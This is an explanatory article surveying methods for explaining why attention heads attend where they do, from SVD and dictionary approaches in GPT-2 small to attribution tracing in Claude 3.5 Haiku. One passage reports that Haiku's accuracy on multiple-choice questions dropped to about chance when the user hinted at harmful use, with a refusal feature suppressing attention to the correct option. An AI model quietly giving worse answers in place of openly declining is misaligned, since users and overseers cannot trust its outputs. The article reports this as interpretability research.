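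The contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1, so together they gave a five-dimensional subspace. Within it, queries for a category lined up with the keys of its items. In 1,000 test prompts, swapping two keys' components in this subspace moved attention from an item in the requested category to an item in another category. This had a much larger effect than swapping their components in a random five-dimensional subspace. But some of the attention stayed on the original item, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the head also uses features their contrast doesn't capture.

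The rank of 1 is less informative than the interventions. If every query in the fruit contrast is for fruit, the queries barely vary, so each average is close to the average query times an average key. Subtracting two products that share the same query gives a matrix of rank 1 whatever the head does with fruit.

Their second case is binding, where the model has to track which things belong together. A typical prompt begins "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z." and ends with a question about which box contains the banana. Earlier work had found three mechanisms models use to answer, and Lee and colleagues studied two of them. The model can use order, identifying the banana as the second item and retrieving the second box. It can also use the word itself, retrieving the box that came with "banana", which Lee and colleagues call the lexical mechanism.

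Lee and colleagues used different contrasts to separate order from the word. Every prompt contained nine items and nine boxes, and they kept the heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, which left nine heads in Llama. To isolate order, they always asked about the same item and shuffled its place in the list, then contrasted the box in the matching place with the others. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt and replaced the item being asked about with another, such as a pen, keeping the place in the list the same. They then contrasted the box's key in the original with its key in the copy.

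The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical subspace usually had rank 9 or 10. These ranks levelled off once the contrast included enough items. Swapping either subspace between the right box and a wrong one moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. The order result also held for items left out of the contrast, so it doesn't depend on one particular word.

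Lee and colleagues can also divide each attention score between the two mechanisms. They split the query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the lexical subspace and a remainder. The score is linear in the query, so the scores from the three parts add up to the full score for every token. If the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever subspace they remove first. They remove the order subspace first because it has the lower rank.

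They illustrate the split with one sentence and don't give each part's average share over many prompts. In that sentence, the lexical part contributes more to the score than the order part, perhaps only because its subspace is larger, and the two parts leave some of the score unexplained. The split also reveals mistakes that the attention pattern could hide, since the order part raises the score of one wrong box and the lexical part that of another.

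The main limitation is that researchers have to know which feature to look for. A contrast can confirm that a head matches on order or category, but it can't list everything the head matches on.

### Taking the directions from the weights

Franco and Crovella avoid this problem by applying the SVD to the QK matrix itself. If its singular values are $\sigma_m$ and its singular vectors are $u_m$ and $v_m$, the score becomes

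$$s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \sum_{m=1}^{d_{head}} (u_m^\top x_q)\, \sigma_m\, (v_m^\top x_k)$$

Each term multiplies the query-side vector's component along $u_m$ by the key-side vector's component along $v_m$. In GPT-2 small the sum has at most 64 terms, while a pair of SAE reconstructions can easily produce thousands. The sum is exact, apart from the adjustments for biases and rotary embeddings, and computing it requires no training or choice of features.

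This is useful only if a few terms dominate for a given pair of tokens. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, call this the sparse decomposition hypothesis. They tested it on GPT-2 small with 256 indirect object prompts. They looked at cases where a head gave more than half its attention to a single token other than the first.

To separate signal from noise, they find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, discard it, and keep the rest. Suppose the terms are 5, 2, 1, −0.5, −1.5 and −2. All of them except the 5 add up to −1, so the rule keeps only the 5. In GPT-2 small it typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. Part of this sparsity comes from the rule, because it lets negative terms cancel most of the positive ones. The rule works on the score of a single token, so it may keep a term that is equally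 large for every key and therefore has no effect on attention.

It is also unclear whether singular vectors correspond to features. An SVD always returns directions at right angles, whereas features in superposition overlap. If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors aren't unique, since any rotation within the plane they span works equally well. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, acknowledge that several studies had assumed the correspondence without a sound justification, and set out to explain when and why it holds.

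### Relative attention

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turned the approach into a general method called attention-causal communication (ACC). For a head that attends from one token to another, the method searches for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace that explain the attention. If those components hadn't written into that subspace, the head would not have attended there.

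The softmax makes this hard because it is nonlinear, so the effects of several components on an attention weight don't simply add up. Franco and Crovella's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, gives the linear measure that they use in its place. Relative attention is the score of the chosen key minus the average score of the other keys. With positions numbered from 1, so that position $q$ can attend to $q$ tokens,

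$$r_{qk} = s_{qk} - \frac{1}{q-1} \sum_{j \le q,\; j \ne k} s_{qj}$$

If there are only two keys, this is the score difference from the previous section. With more keys, it still removes any term that is the same for all of them. It also has a guaranteed link to the softmax. If a key receives more than an even share of the attention, $1/q$, its relative attention is positive. (If its score were no higher than the average of the others, the others' exponentials would add up to at least $q-1$ times its own, and its share could not exceed $1/q$.)

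The reverse does not hold, because a key can have positive relative attention and still receive less than an even share of the attention. Suppose three keys have scores of 4, 3 and −10. The second receives 27% of the attention, but its relative attention is $3-(-3)=6$. Lowering the last score to −20 would raise the second key's relative attention to 11 and leave the attention weights almost unchanged. Relative attention gives full weight to differences among low-scoring tokens, which have almost no effect on the softmax.

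Franco and Crovella first write relative attention as a sum over singular directions and take the smallest set of directions whose terms reach the total. They then write the residual vector as a sum of the outputs of earlier components, calculate how much each output contributes within the subspace those directions span, and again take the smallest set that reaches the total. Repeating this for each attention head they find produces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without patching, comparison prompts or SAEs.

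The subspaces were consistently small, and the circuits performed about as well as those found by established methods. Intervening on the signals, which are the components' contributions within these subspaces, changed the model's task performance but hardly changed the direction of the residual vectors. The traces also revealed signals that make heads attend to the first token by default. In GPT-2 small, these signals were in the tokens the head could attend to, while in Gemma 2 2B they were in the attending token.

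### Testing against the actual softmax

Franco and colleagues later revised ACC into ACC++, which they used for the prompt-by-prompt tracing of GPT-2 small mentioned earlier. ACC chose directions and components separately, so it could add a component to the circuit with a whole subspace when only one direction mattered. ACC++ treats each pair of a component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal.

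ACC++ also replaces relative attention with the actual attention weight. It first ranks the candidate signals by Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the real input and therefore relies less on the tiny gradients of a saturated softmax. It then removes the candidates one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and recomputes the softmax each time until the weight on the chosen token falls below a threshold. The explanation consists of the signals removed by that point. When the candidates are on the key side, ACC++ also removes them from all the competing keys.

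The new circuits are much smaller. These are the averages for indirect object prompts:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

An edge is one signal from an earlier component to a head. The same component must count as more than one node when it acts at different positions, because GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The 85 nodes are therefore not comparable with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. Most signals use one singular direction. Removing some of the signals often had a measurable effect on the indirect object task, even though the residual vectors before and after removal had a cosine similarity close to 0.99.

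The threshold test shows that the removed signals together kept the attention weight up, but not that they are the only signals that could have done so. Removing candidates greedily doesn't guarantee the smallest set. Franco and colleagues also set the threshold with a rule of thumb for each model and dataset. They can't trace a signal back through an MLP layer, so they can report that the layer wrote the signal but not why.

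To interpret the signals, Franco and colleagues collected the token pairs on which each signal was strongest and asked a language model for a short description. They then tested whether a language-model judge accepted the description more often for such pairs than for random ones. By this standard, 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, as were 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. A description passes if it does better than chance, which is a fairly low bar. The median accuracy of the descriptions was 0.70 in GPT-2 small and 0.60 in Gemma, compared with a published figure of 0.76 for SAE features.

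The signals show in more detail why GPT-2 small's circuit depends on the order of the names. For example, in the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the indirect object, Kelly, comes second. Four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head, L8H6, writes the same signal at the final "to". The Name Mover L9H9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match.

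That can't work when the indirect object comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". For these prompts, L9H9 receives different signals, whose descriptions are vaguer and relate to parallel or repeated structure. The summed query-side signals that enter L9H9 in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. So the head attends to the right name and copies it in both cases, but the reason it attends there depends on the sentence.

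This pattern doesn't hold for every model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by surface wording, such as whether the prompt opened with "While" or "Then". In mGPT, a multilingual model, they grouped first by name order and then by language, so English and French prompts used many of the same components but not always the same signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for genetic distance, though these were calculated from only six pairs of languages.

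### Learning a dictionary and a mask

Singular vectors give at most as many directions as the head has dimensions. A learned dictionary can have more, and it can be trained directly on the attention pattern. Wynroe (also spelled Wynrow) and Sharkey (2024) trained such dictionaries for layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

They trained two sparse networks per layer. Each takes the normalised residual vector and represents it with up to 2,400 features. One network uses its features to produce the queries for all 12 heads, and the other produces the keys. They trained the networks to make the resulting attention patterns match the model's own, rather than to reproduce their input as an SAE does, because much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores too low to matter after the softmax.

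Rotating every query and key in the same way doesn't change their dot products, so the networks could learn rotated versions of the real vectors. To prevent this during training, Wynroe and Sharkey also scored the new queries against the model's own keys, and the new keys against the model's own queries.

The second stage is to find the feature pairs that matter. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, a layer has about 69 million entries. An entry's size is a poor guide to its importance because it doesn't show how strongly the two features fire or whether they ever occur together. Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask that multiplies each entry, with a penalty that pushes the mask towards zero wherever an entry isn't needed to reproduce the pattern. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer.

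Much of that reduction came from features that never fire. In layer 10, for example, only 270 of the 2,400 query features and 466 of the 2,400 key features were live. The mask removed 80–90% of the pairs among live features. Wynroe and Sharkey see the low counts partly as evidence that attention uses few of the features in the residual stream, but they acknowledge that better training might have kept more features alive.

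About 14 to 20 features were active at a time in each network, and the reconstructed patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because performance was measured as the share recovered relative to removing the attention pattern altogether, and removing it did not hurt the model very much. A fairer comparison is with an early trial in which Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries to reproduce the queries and keys themselves. Those dictionaries needed about 16,000 features to match the patterns comparably well, though Wynroe and Sharkey had not spent much time tuning them.

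As a check, Wynroe and Sharkey looked at two known heads from the indirect object circuit, the Name Mover L10H0 and the copy-suppression head L10H7. The same pair of features was the most active in both heads. The key feature fires on names, and the query feature fires on words that often precede a name, such as prepositions and conjunctions. Another query feature, for titles that a name should follow, also matched the name feature. L10H0 attended to names more strongly with some of these query features than with others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this could hint at why GPT-2 small has several Name Movers, since each might specialise in certain reasons for looking up a name.

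The result does not show that one head raises the logit of the name it attends to while the other lowers it. It explains why the heads attend to names in general, but not why they prefer "Mary" to "John".

Some of the features were not sparse. One query feature fired very often and matched a key feature that was active only on the marker at the beginning of a text. This query feature seems to make several heads attend to the marker when attending elsewhere would not be useful, which agrees with the default-attention signals in Franco and Crovella's traces. Many other features and pairs remained unexplained.

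### QK diagonalization

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to avoid the large table of pairs altogether. In QK diagonalization, each query feature can interact with only one key feature. Separate encoders turn the head's query into activations $a_i$ and its key into activations $b_i$, and the score is approximated by

$$s_{qk} \approx \sum_i a_i(q)\, b_i(k)$$

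A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern, and training reduces the squared difference between this pattern and the real one while penalising active features. If it worked, a list of a few thousand pairs would replace a table of millions of entries. Each pair would be simple to interpret, as meaning that the head attends more when the query has one property and the key has another.

Jermyn and colleagues could not get this version to work well. They call a reconstruction faithful if its normalised error is about 0.25 or less, and they struggled to reach that level while using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. The SVD already gives every score exactly, with one product per dimension, so a dictionary that needed 64 active pairs for a 64-dimensional head would be no more compact.

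In almost every variation, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, and adding more features didn't help. When Jermyn and colleagues trained on a single head, the other features usually died or fired too rarely to matter. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, the other features stayed active but cancelled out, half adding to the attention scores and half subtracting from them.

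The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and many did more than match identical tokens. Some handled induction on surnames, on syllables within words that start with C or K, or on words for directions. So the method found real structure, but only for one kind of attention.

Jermyn and colleagues offer two explanations. The architecture may be wrong, in that no reasonable number of one-to-one pairs can reproduce how attention patterns form, or the problem may be only in the training set-up. They lean towards the first explanation, though they present all of this as preliminary.

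Other results partly support the architectural explanation. The lexical subspaces that Lee and colleagues found had nine or ten dimensions, and a single pair of directions can't match that many independent properties. Wynroe and Sharkey reproduced attention patterns with few active features when each query feature could interact with many key features. Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers, loses accuracy when its heads have fewer query-key dimensions. But these studies used different models and measures of error, so they don't isolate the effect of one-to-one pairing.

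The cancelling features, however, show that training did not find the best solution the architecture allows. They increase the sparsity penalty without reducing the error, so deleting them would have improved the training objective. Both explanations could be partly right. Jermyn and colleagues next gave each feature several dimensions on both sides, with a dot product in place of the simple product $a_i b_i$.

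## Tracing single prompts in a production model

QK diagonalization was an attempt to describe everything an attention layer might match. On a single prompt, most of that description is unnecessary because most features are inactive and most heads contribute little to the answer. Kamath and colleagues used this to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For each prompt, they identified the heads that carried the information behind the model's answer, then used QK attributions to find out why those heads attended where they did.

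### Attribution graphs

The method extends the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position and the most likely output tokens. Each link has a weight that measures how much its first node contributes to its second.

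The features come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The graph also has error nodes, which represent the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the actual MLP outputs. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

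To keep the links linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values they had on the prompt. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ then has the strength

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the summed weight of every path from that feature to $t$ through the frozen heads and the residual stream. A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

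Once the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had hardly any influence on that completion, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns.

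For other prompts, the attribution graph omits the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong link from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit, which shows only that the model copied the word from earlier in the prompt. Researchers studying two-layer models had already gone further, explaining that an induction head attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could look like a step backwards here.

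### One head step at a time

The links don't show which heads were involved or why they attended. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the routes between two features, and at each layer a route can go through any of the heads or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, there are $13^6$ routes across six layers, or about 4.8 million, which is too many to list the contribution of each one, even before counting the positions a route could visit.

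Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, with a separate SAE for each layer. Every link then spans a single layer, so information passes through at most one head along any path within it. Several heads in that layer can still carry the same link in parallel.

They also tried training SAEs on the output of each attention layer, and training multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features carried by fixed mixtures of heads. With both methods, reconstruction errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

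With only one layer to cross, it is easy to work out each head's share of a link, which they call its head loading. For a source feature with direction $d_s$ and a target feature with direction $d_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\ell_h = a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\right) A^{h}_{ts}$$

The activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ measure how strongly the two features fire. The term in brackets measures how far the head's OV matrix turns the source direction into the target direction. $A^{h}_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's position. The loadings of all the heads in the layer add up to attention's part of the link, and the MLP layer and the residual connection account for the rest.

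For example, suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the target an activation of 3. A head with an OV term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head might put a weight of 0.95 on the same token, but if its OV term is zero, its loading is zero. Head loadings therefore identify heads that both attended to the token and moved the relevant information, which attention patterns can't do. QK attributions explain the factor $A^{h}_{ts}$.

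The drawback is that attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear. A transcoder makes the MLP's nonlinear units into nodes, so the links between nodes stay linear. When a link between two residual-stream features passes through an MLP layer, it includes the nonlinearity, so the attribution has to rely on the gradient at the current activations.

Gradient-based attributions can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's output is the amount by which its total input exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise, and two features each contribute 1. The output is 0.5. The gradient attributes 1 to each feature, but removing either one would lower the output by only 0.5. Kamath and colleagues accept the risk that some attributions will be impossible to interpret or will apply only to the exact prompt.

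### Two lookups behind "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues traced the "Sally" prediction back from the second "Aunt" and found that a small set of heads carried it from the first "Sally". The QK attributions suggested that these heads attended there because they favored name tokens of any kind, and the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test the second reason, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, about 3–10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads' keys. They didn't change what the heads would copy from "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. So the heads needed those features to find the right token, though the model still had enough information to predict an aunt's name.

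Induction also needs an earlier step, in which "Sally" receives the information that it follows "Aunt". Most of the links between these two tokens connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones went through the same few heads. The QK attributions for these heads mainly paired "first name" features on the query side with "title preceding name" features on the key side. These heads seem to attend from a name to its title, whereas the textbook previous-token head attends one position back regardless of the tokens.

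The prompt can't show how much position matters, however, because only one title has appeared when the model reaches "Sally". Attending to any title and attending to the previous token therefore give the same result. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis. They expect it to matter when a text contains several titled names, because each name should attend to the nearest title.

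A variation on the prompt showed that one attention score can have several independent causes. In the new version the aunt's name is Mary Sue, and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed strongly to the score, but the cross terms were weak:

| Query feature | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
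| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "name of aunt/uncle" | weak | strong |

A single shared direction couldn't produce this pattern, because the table must have a rank of at least 2. In a table of rank 1, the product of the two diagonal entries equals the product of the other two, so two strong diagonal entries would require at least one strong cross term. One of the matches is ordinary induction on the word "Mary", while the other depends on the kind of name. Kamath and colleagues say that even this is greatly oversimplified, since several other kinds of feature pair also contributed.

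### Why steering takes so many heads

A small set of heads carried "Sally" to the final token, but steering had to cover up to a tenth of the heads in the model. Two possible reasons are redundancy, where several heads each perform the whole lookup, and attention superposition, where each head performs only part of it.

Kamath and colleagues propose a third reason, which they call the "hydra head" effect. When one head stops attending to "Sally", another head in a later layer starts attending to it. GPT-2 small's Backup Name Movers similarly take over when the Name Movers are removed.

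To check this, Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering. They then needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Freezing prevents the other heads from changing where they attend in response to the steering, but a head that was already attending to "Sally" continues to do so. Freezing therefore wouldn't reduce the number of heads needed if the heads were merely redundant or in superposition. The result is good evidence that later heads compensate, although it comes from a footnote, and Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study to future work.

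It isn't clear exactly which heads compensate. Kamath and colleagues chose to steer heads with high loadings, but a head loading includes the attention weight, so a head that originally ignored "Sally" would have a loading close to zero. The longer list may have included some heads with fairly low loadings, or some heads that already attended to "Sally" may have begun to attend to it more.

Compensation matters for attention superposition because the number of heads a researcher must disable to stop a behaviour can exceed the number that normally produce it. A single head could produce the behaviour on an ordinary run, but if nine others would take over one after another, the researcher would have to disable all ten. Someone who counted the ten would wrongly conclude that they normally share the job.

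Loadings from a run without interventions are better evidence, because a head that contributes only after an intervention has a small loading in such a run. Comparing heads within one layer would also help, because they all read the same residual vectors, so changing one cannot affect the others.

Compensation doesn't explain everything, because even with the other patterns frozen, the number of heads could have been as high as nearly 5% of the total. This experiment can't show whether those heads are redundant copies or each do part of the lookup. Evidence for superposition would have to include heads that make little sense individually but make sense together. In later work on the same model, Luger and colleagues suspected that some attention units are spread across heads in this way, but they had no confirmed example from any real language model.

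### Opposites and multiple choice

Given the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand" ("big"). The earlier attribution graph linked features for smallness to features for largeness. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that these links went through "opposite heads", which reverse the meaning of what they copy, but they couldn't confirm this or explain what would make such heads act on this prompt and not on others.

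Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried the links from small to large. The QK attributions pointed to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted "grand" much less strongly and began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

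These interventions act on the queries and keys, so they explain how the prompt's request for an opposite reaches the heads, but not how an OV matrix can turn "small" into "large" or how many other pairs of opposites the same heads can handle.

In the multiple-choice case, the prompt is a question about what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B". Before QK attributions were available, Ameisen and colleagues had found three features that seemed to fire on the correct option in questions like this, but they could only guess how the features led the model to the letter B. One possibility was that the model labels "B" and "1945" as belonging together and uses that label to attend directly to the letter.

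Kamath and colleagues found that a fairly small group of heads carried the answer, and that "correct answer" features on the key side attracted their attention. Part of the attraction came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The attraction was stronger when the query contained features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question.

To test this, they steered the "correct answer" features down on option B, both alone and while steering them up on A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer supported the mechanism. Each intervention covered every token from one option's text to the start of the next option's, so it doesn't show which of those tokens mattered.

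This explains how Haiku retrieves an answer already marked as correct, but not how it identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 as the year the war ended and from features for the end of the war in the question. The trace stopped there because error nodes hid the contributions from other tokens.

A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) studied heads of this kind on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to about chance when a sentence before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The "correct answer" features usually still fired more strongly on the correct option, but the heads no longer attended to it reliably because a refusal feature on the query side interacted negatively with harm-related features on the key side, which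 lowered the attention scores.

Steering the refusal feature down restored most of the lost accuracy, even when the researchers steered it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The "correct answer" match therefore isn't limited to the question about the war, though other features can override it in the same heads. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain.

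### Checking that a banana is yellow

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Certain heads seem to compare the word "banana" directly with the colour word in the question. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

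Tracing back from the answer led to a feature for plausible properties for yellow, and to a feature for statements that don't fit together for red. Both features received strong input from features at "banana", including fairly generic features for nouns. These inputs differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results. The important difference was that one set of heads, the concordance heads, carried the inputs for yellow, while another set, the discordance heads, carried them for red.

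Both sets attend from the colour back to "banana", but the feature pairs affect their scores in opposite ways:

| Heads | "yellow" with "banana" | "red" with "banana" | Output at the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | raises the score | lowers the score | plausible property |
| Discordance heads | lowers the score | raises the score | discordant statement |

Here, the decision about whether the statement is true comes from where the heads attend. A graph with frozen attention patterns would show information moving from "banana" to the colour in both cases and would leave out the step that determines whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".

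Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt. They steered one "red" feature up and one "yellow" feature down in the queries of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate steering.

They also scaled the heads' outputs directly and found that scaling a single concordance or discordance head could be enough to flip the answer, and that scaling several together had a stronger effect. This is compatible with the need to steer many heads in the "Sally" case, because one head's increased output can outweigh the rest of the model, whereas the other heads can compensate when one is silenced. Neither experiment shows how much a single head contributes on an ordinary run.

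It took stronger steering to change "No" to "Yes" with the concordance heads than to change "Yes" to "No" with the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if every check succeeds. One failed check would then be enough to reject it, just as a person can reject an answer to a multiplication problem because it has far too many digits.

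The same heads also distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. Haiku accepts 18+5=23 and rejects 18+6=23. The concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number in the sum when the sum is correct, and the discordance heads do so when it is incorrect. At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5. This feature raises the concordance heads' scores for "5" and lowers them for "6", and it does the opposite for the discordance heads. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. The evidence for these prompts comes from attention patterns and QK attributions, not from steering.

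Other evidence for the two roles doesn't depend on a prompt at all. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. If a direction $v$ is an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\, \lVert v \rVert^2$$

A positive eigenvalue therefore means the head gives a high score when the query and key share that direction, and a negative one means it gives a low score. This fits heads that respond to agreement and disagreement. The analysis requires no dictionary or feature labels, but it doesn't show which properties the heads can compare, and Kamath and colleagues say that question needs more work.

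### How far the Haiku cases reach

Kamath and colleagues present only a few prompts, and they describe these cases as their first attempts at applying the method. Lindsey and colleagues used earlier attribution graphs, which left attention unexplained. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. That fraction doesn't apply to the newer method, but it shows why we can't judge from a handful of cases how often tracing works. Outsiders can't repeat the steering experiments because Haiku's weights are not public, but they can use Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* to generate related graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model.

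Kamath and colleagues give heads names like "concordance head" based on what they do on the prompt under study, and don't expect a head to have only that role elsewhere. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the ordinary text that most strongly activated one of the answer-selection heads. The concordance and discordance labels have somewhat broader support because those heads play the same roles for colours and for sums, but two kinds of question are still a narrow sample.

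A more basic problem is that attention depends on the differences between positions' scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to search by hand for the pairs that made the head attend more to one position than another.

A complete explanation of the multiple-choice case would include why the heads did not attend to 1776 or 1865. The steering tests partly address this by moving the "correct answer" features between options. But if a head attended to A only because a token that would have scored higher was missing, a list of reasons for its score at A wouldn't show that. In 2026 Luger and colleagues still reported that they could not see such rules because they had studied one pair of tokens at a time.

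The method also doesn't show whether the head is the right unit of analysis. It assigns each head a loading and explains each head's attention score separately. Before QK attributions were part of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues warned that looking at heads individually could mislead if attention superposition occurs. If it does, head loadings would show several heads carrying a link, and each head's list of feature pairs would contain only part of the reason.

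### Tracing without a dictionary

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) work backwards from the output token through whole heads and MLP layers. Their method, UNPACK, uses one run of the model and no SAEs, training, gradients or interventions. It treats both heads and MLP layers as lookups. A head uses its attention weights to select values from other positions, while an MLP layer uses its neurons' activations to select from a fixed set of output vectors.

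UNPACK first measures each component's direct contribution to the target logit, which is called the component's credit. It then divides a head's credit among the positions the head attended to. At each position, it passes the credit on to the earlier components that wrote the head's key, its query and the value it copied. It repeats this for those components until all the credit reaches token embeddings. The result is a set of named paths, such as one from a repeated name through an induction head into the value of an S-Inhibition head.

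Dividing credit in proportion to contributions can produce extreme shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4.9 to a score, dividing each by the total of 0.1 gives shares of 50 and −49. Repeating this through several layers would produce enormous credits. UNPACK therefore stops the denominator from becoming much smaller than the contributions' combined magnitude. This keeps the credits reasonable, but they no longer add up exactly. In a check on ten prompts, the method without this safeguard ranked the indirect object above the second mention of the subject only half the time.

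In the main tests, Chen and colleagues compared six versions of the method on GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts from the indirect object task. The best version gave the indirect object more credit than any other token on 97% of prompts. The others did so on only 1–64%, largely because they gave so much credit to the marker at the start of the text. Following the keys alone is evidently not enough to trace the answer. With the marker excluded, the three versions that followed only keys reached 38–58%, while the three that also followed queries and values reached 98–99%.

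A high rank for the indirect object is only weak evidence that UNPACK has found the circuit, because the model copies that name and any reasonable method should give it credit. So Chen and colleagues also measured how much credit each mention of the subject's name received for promoting that name. In the best version, the first mention received 22.2% and the second 7.3%. In control prompts with no repeated name, the name in the second position received 23.9% for promoting itself. The second mention's low share fits the known circuit, in which that mention triggers suppression of the subject's name.

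UNPACK also recovered the connections between heads that Wang and colleagues had described. S-Inhibition heads always ranked among the 100 largest contributors to the Name Movers' queries, usually in first place. Previous Token Heads ranked among the 100 largest contributors to the Induction Heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. But Chen and colleagues restricted each ranking to the type of connection that the earlier study had identified. Without that restriction, MLP layers and early heads can accumulate large totals just because so many paths pass through them, so the important connections in an unknown circuit would be harder to find.

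They then ran the method on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The indirect object received the most credit on 76% of prompts in the smallest model and on all prompts in the other four. The gap between the first and second mentions of the subject was positive in every model, though it was much smaller in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the next smaller and next larger ones. The larger models may use a similar mechanism, but no circuit had been independently established in these models for comparison.

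Chen and colleagues ran only one test outside the indirect object task, on their scores for how strongly one component influences later layers. For attention, the score measures how much a component's contribution varies across keys, so a contribution that is equal for every key scores zero. They computed the scores on 1,000 sentences of general text, then removed selected components from the input to later attention layers and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the damage from removing it averaged 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model.

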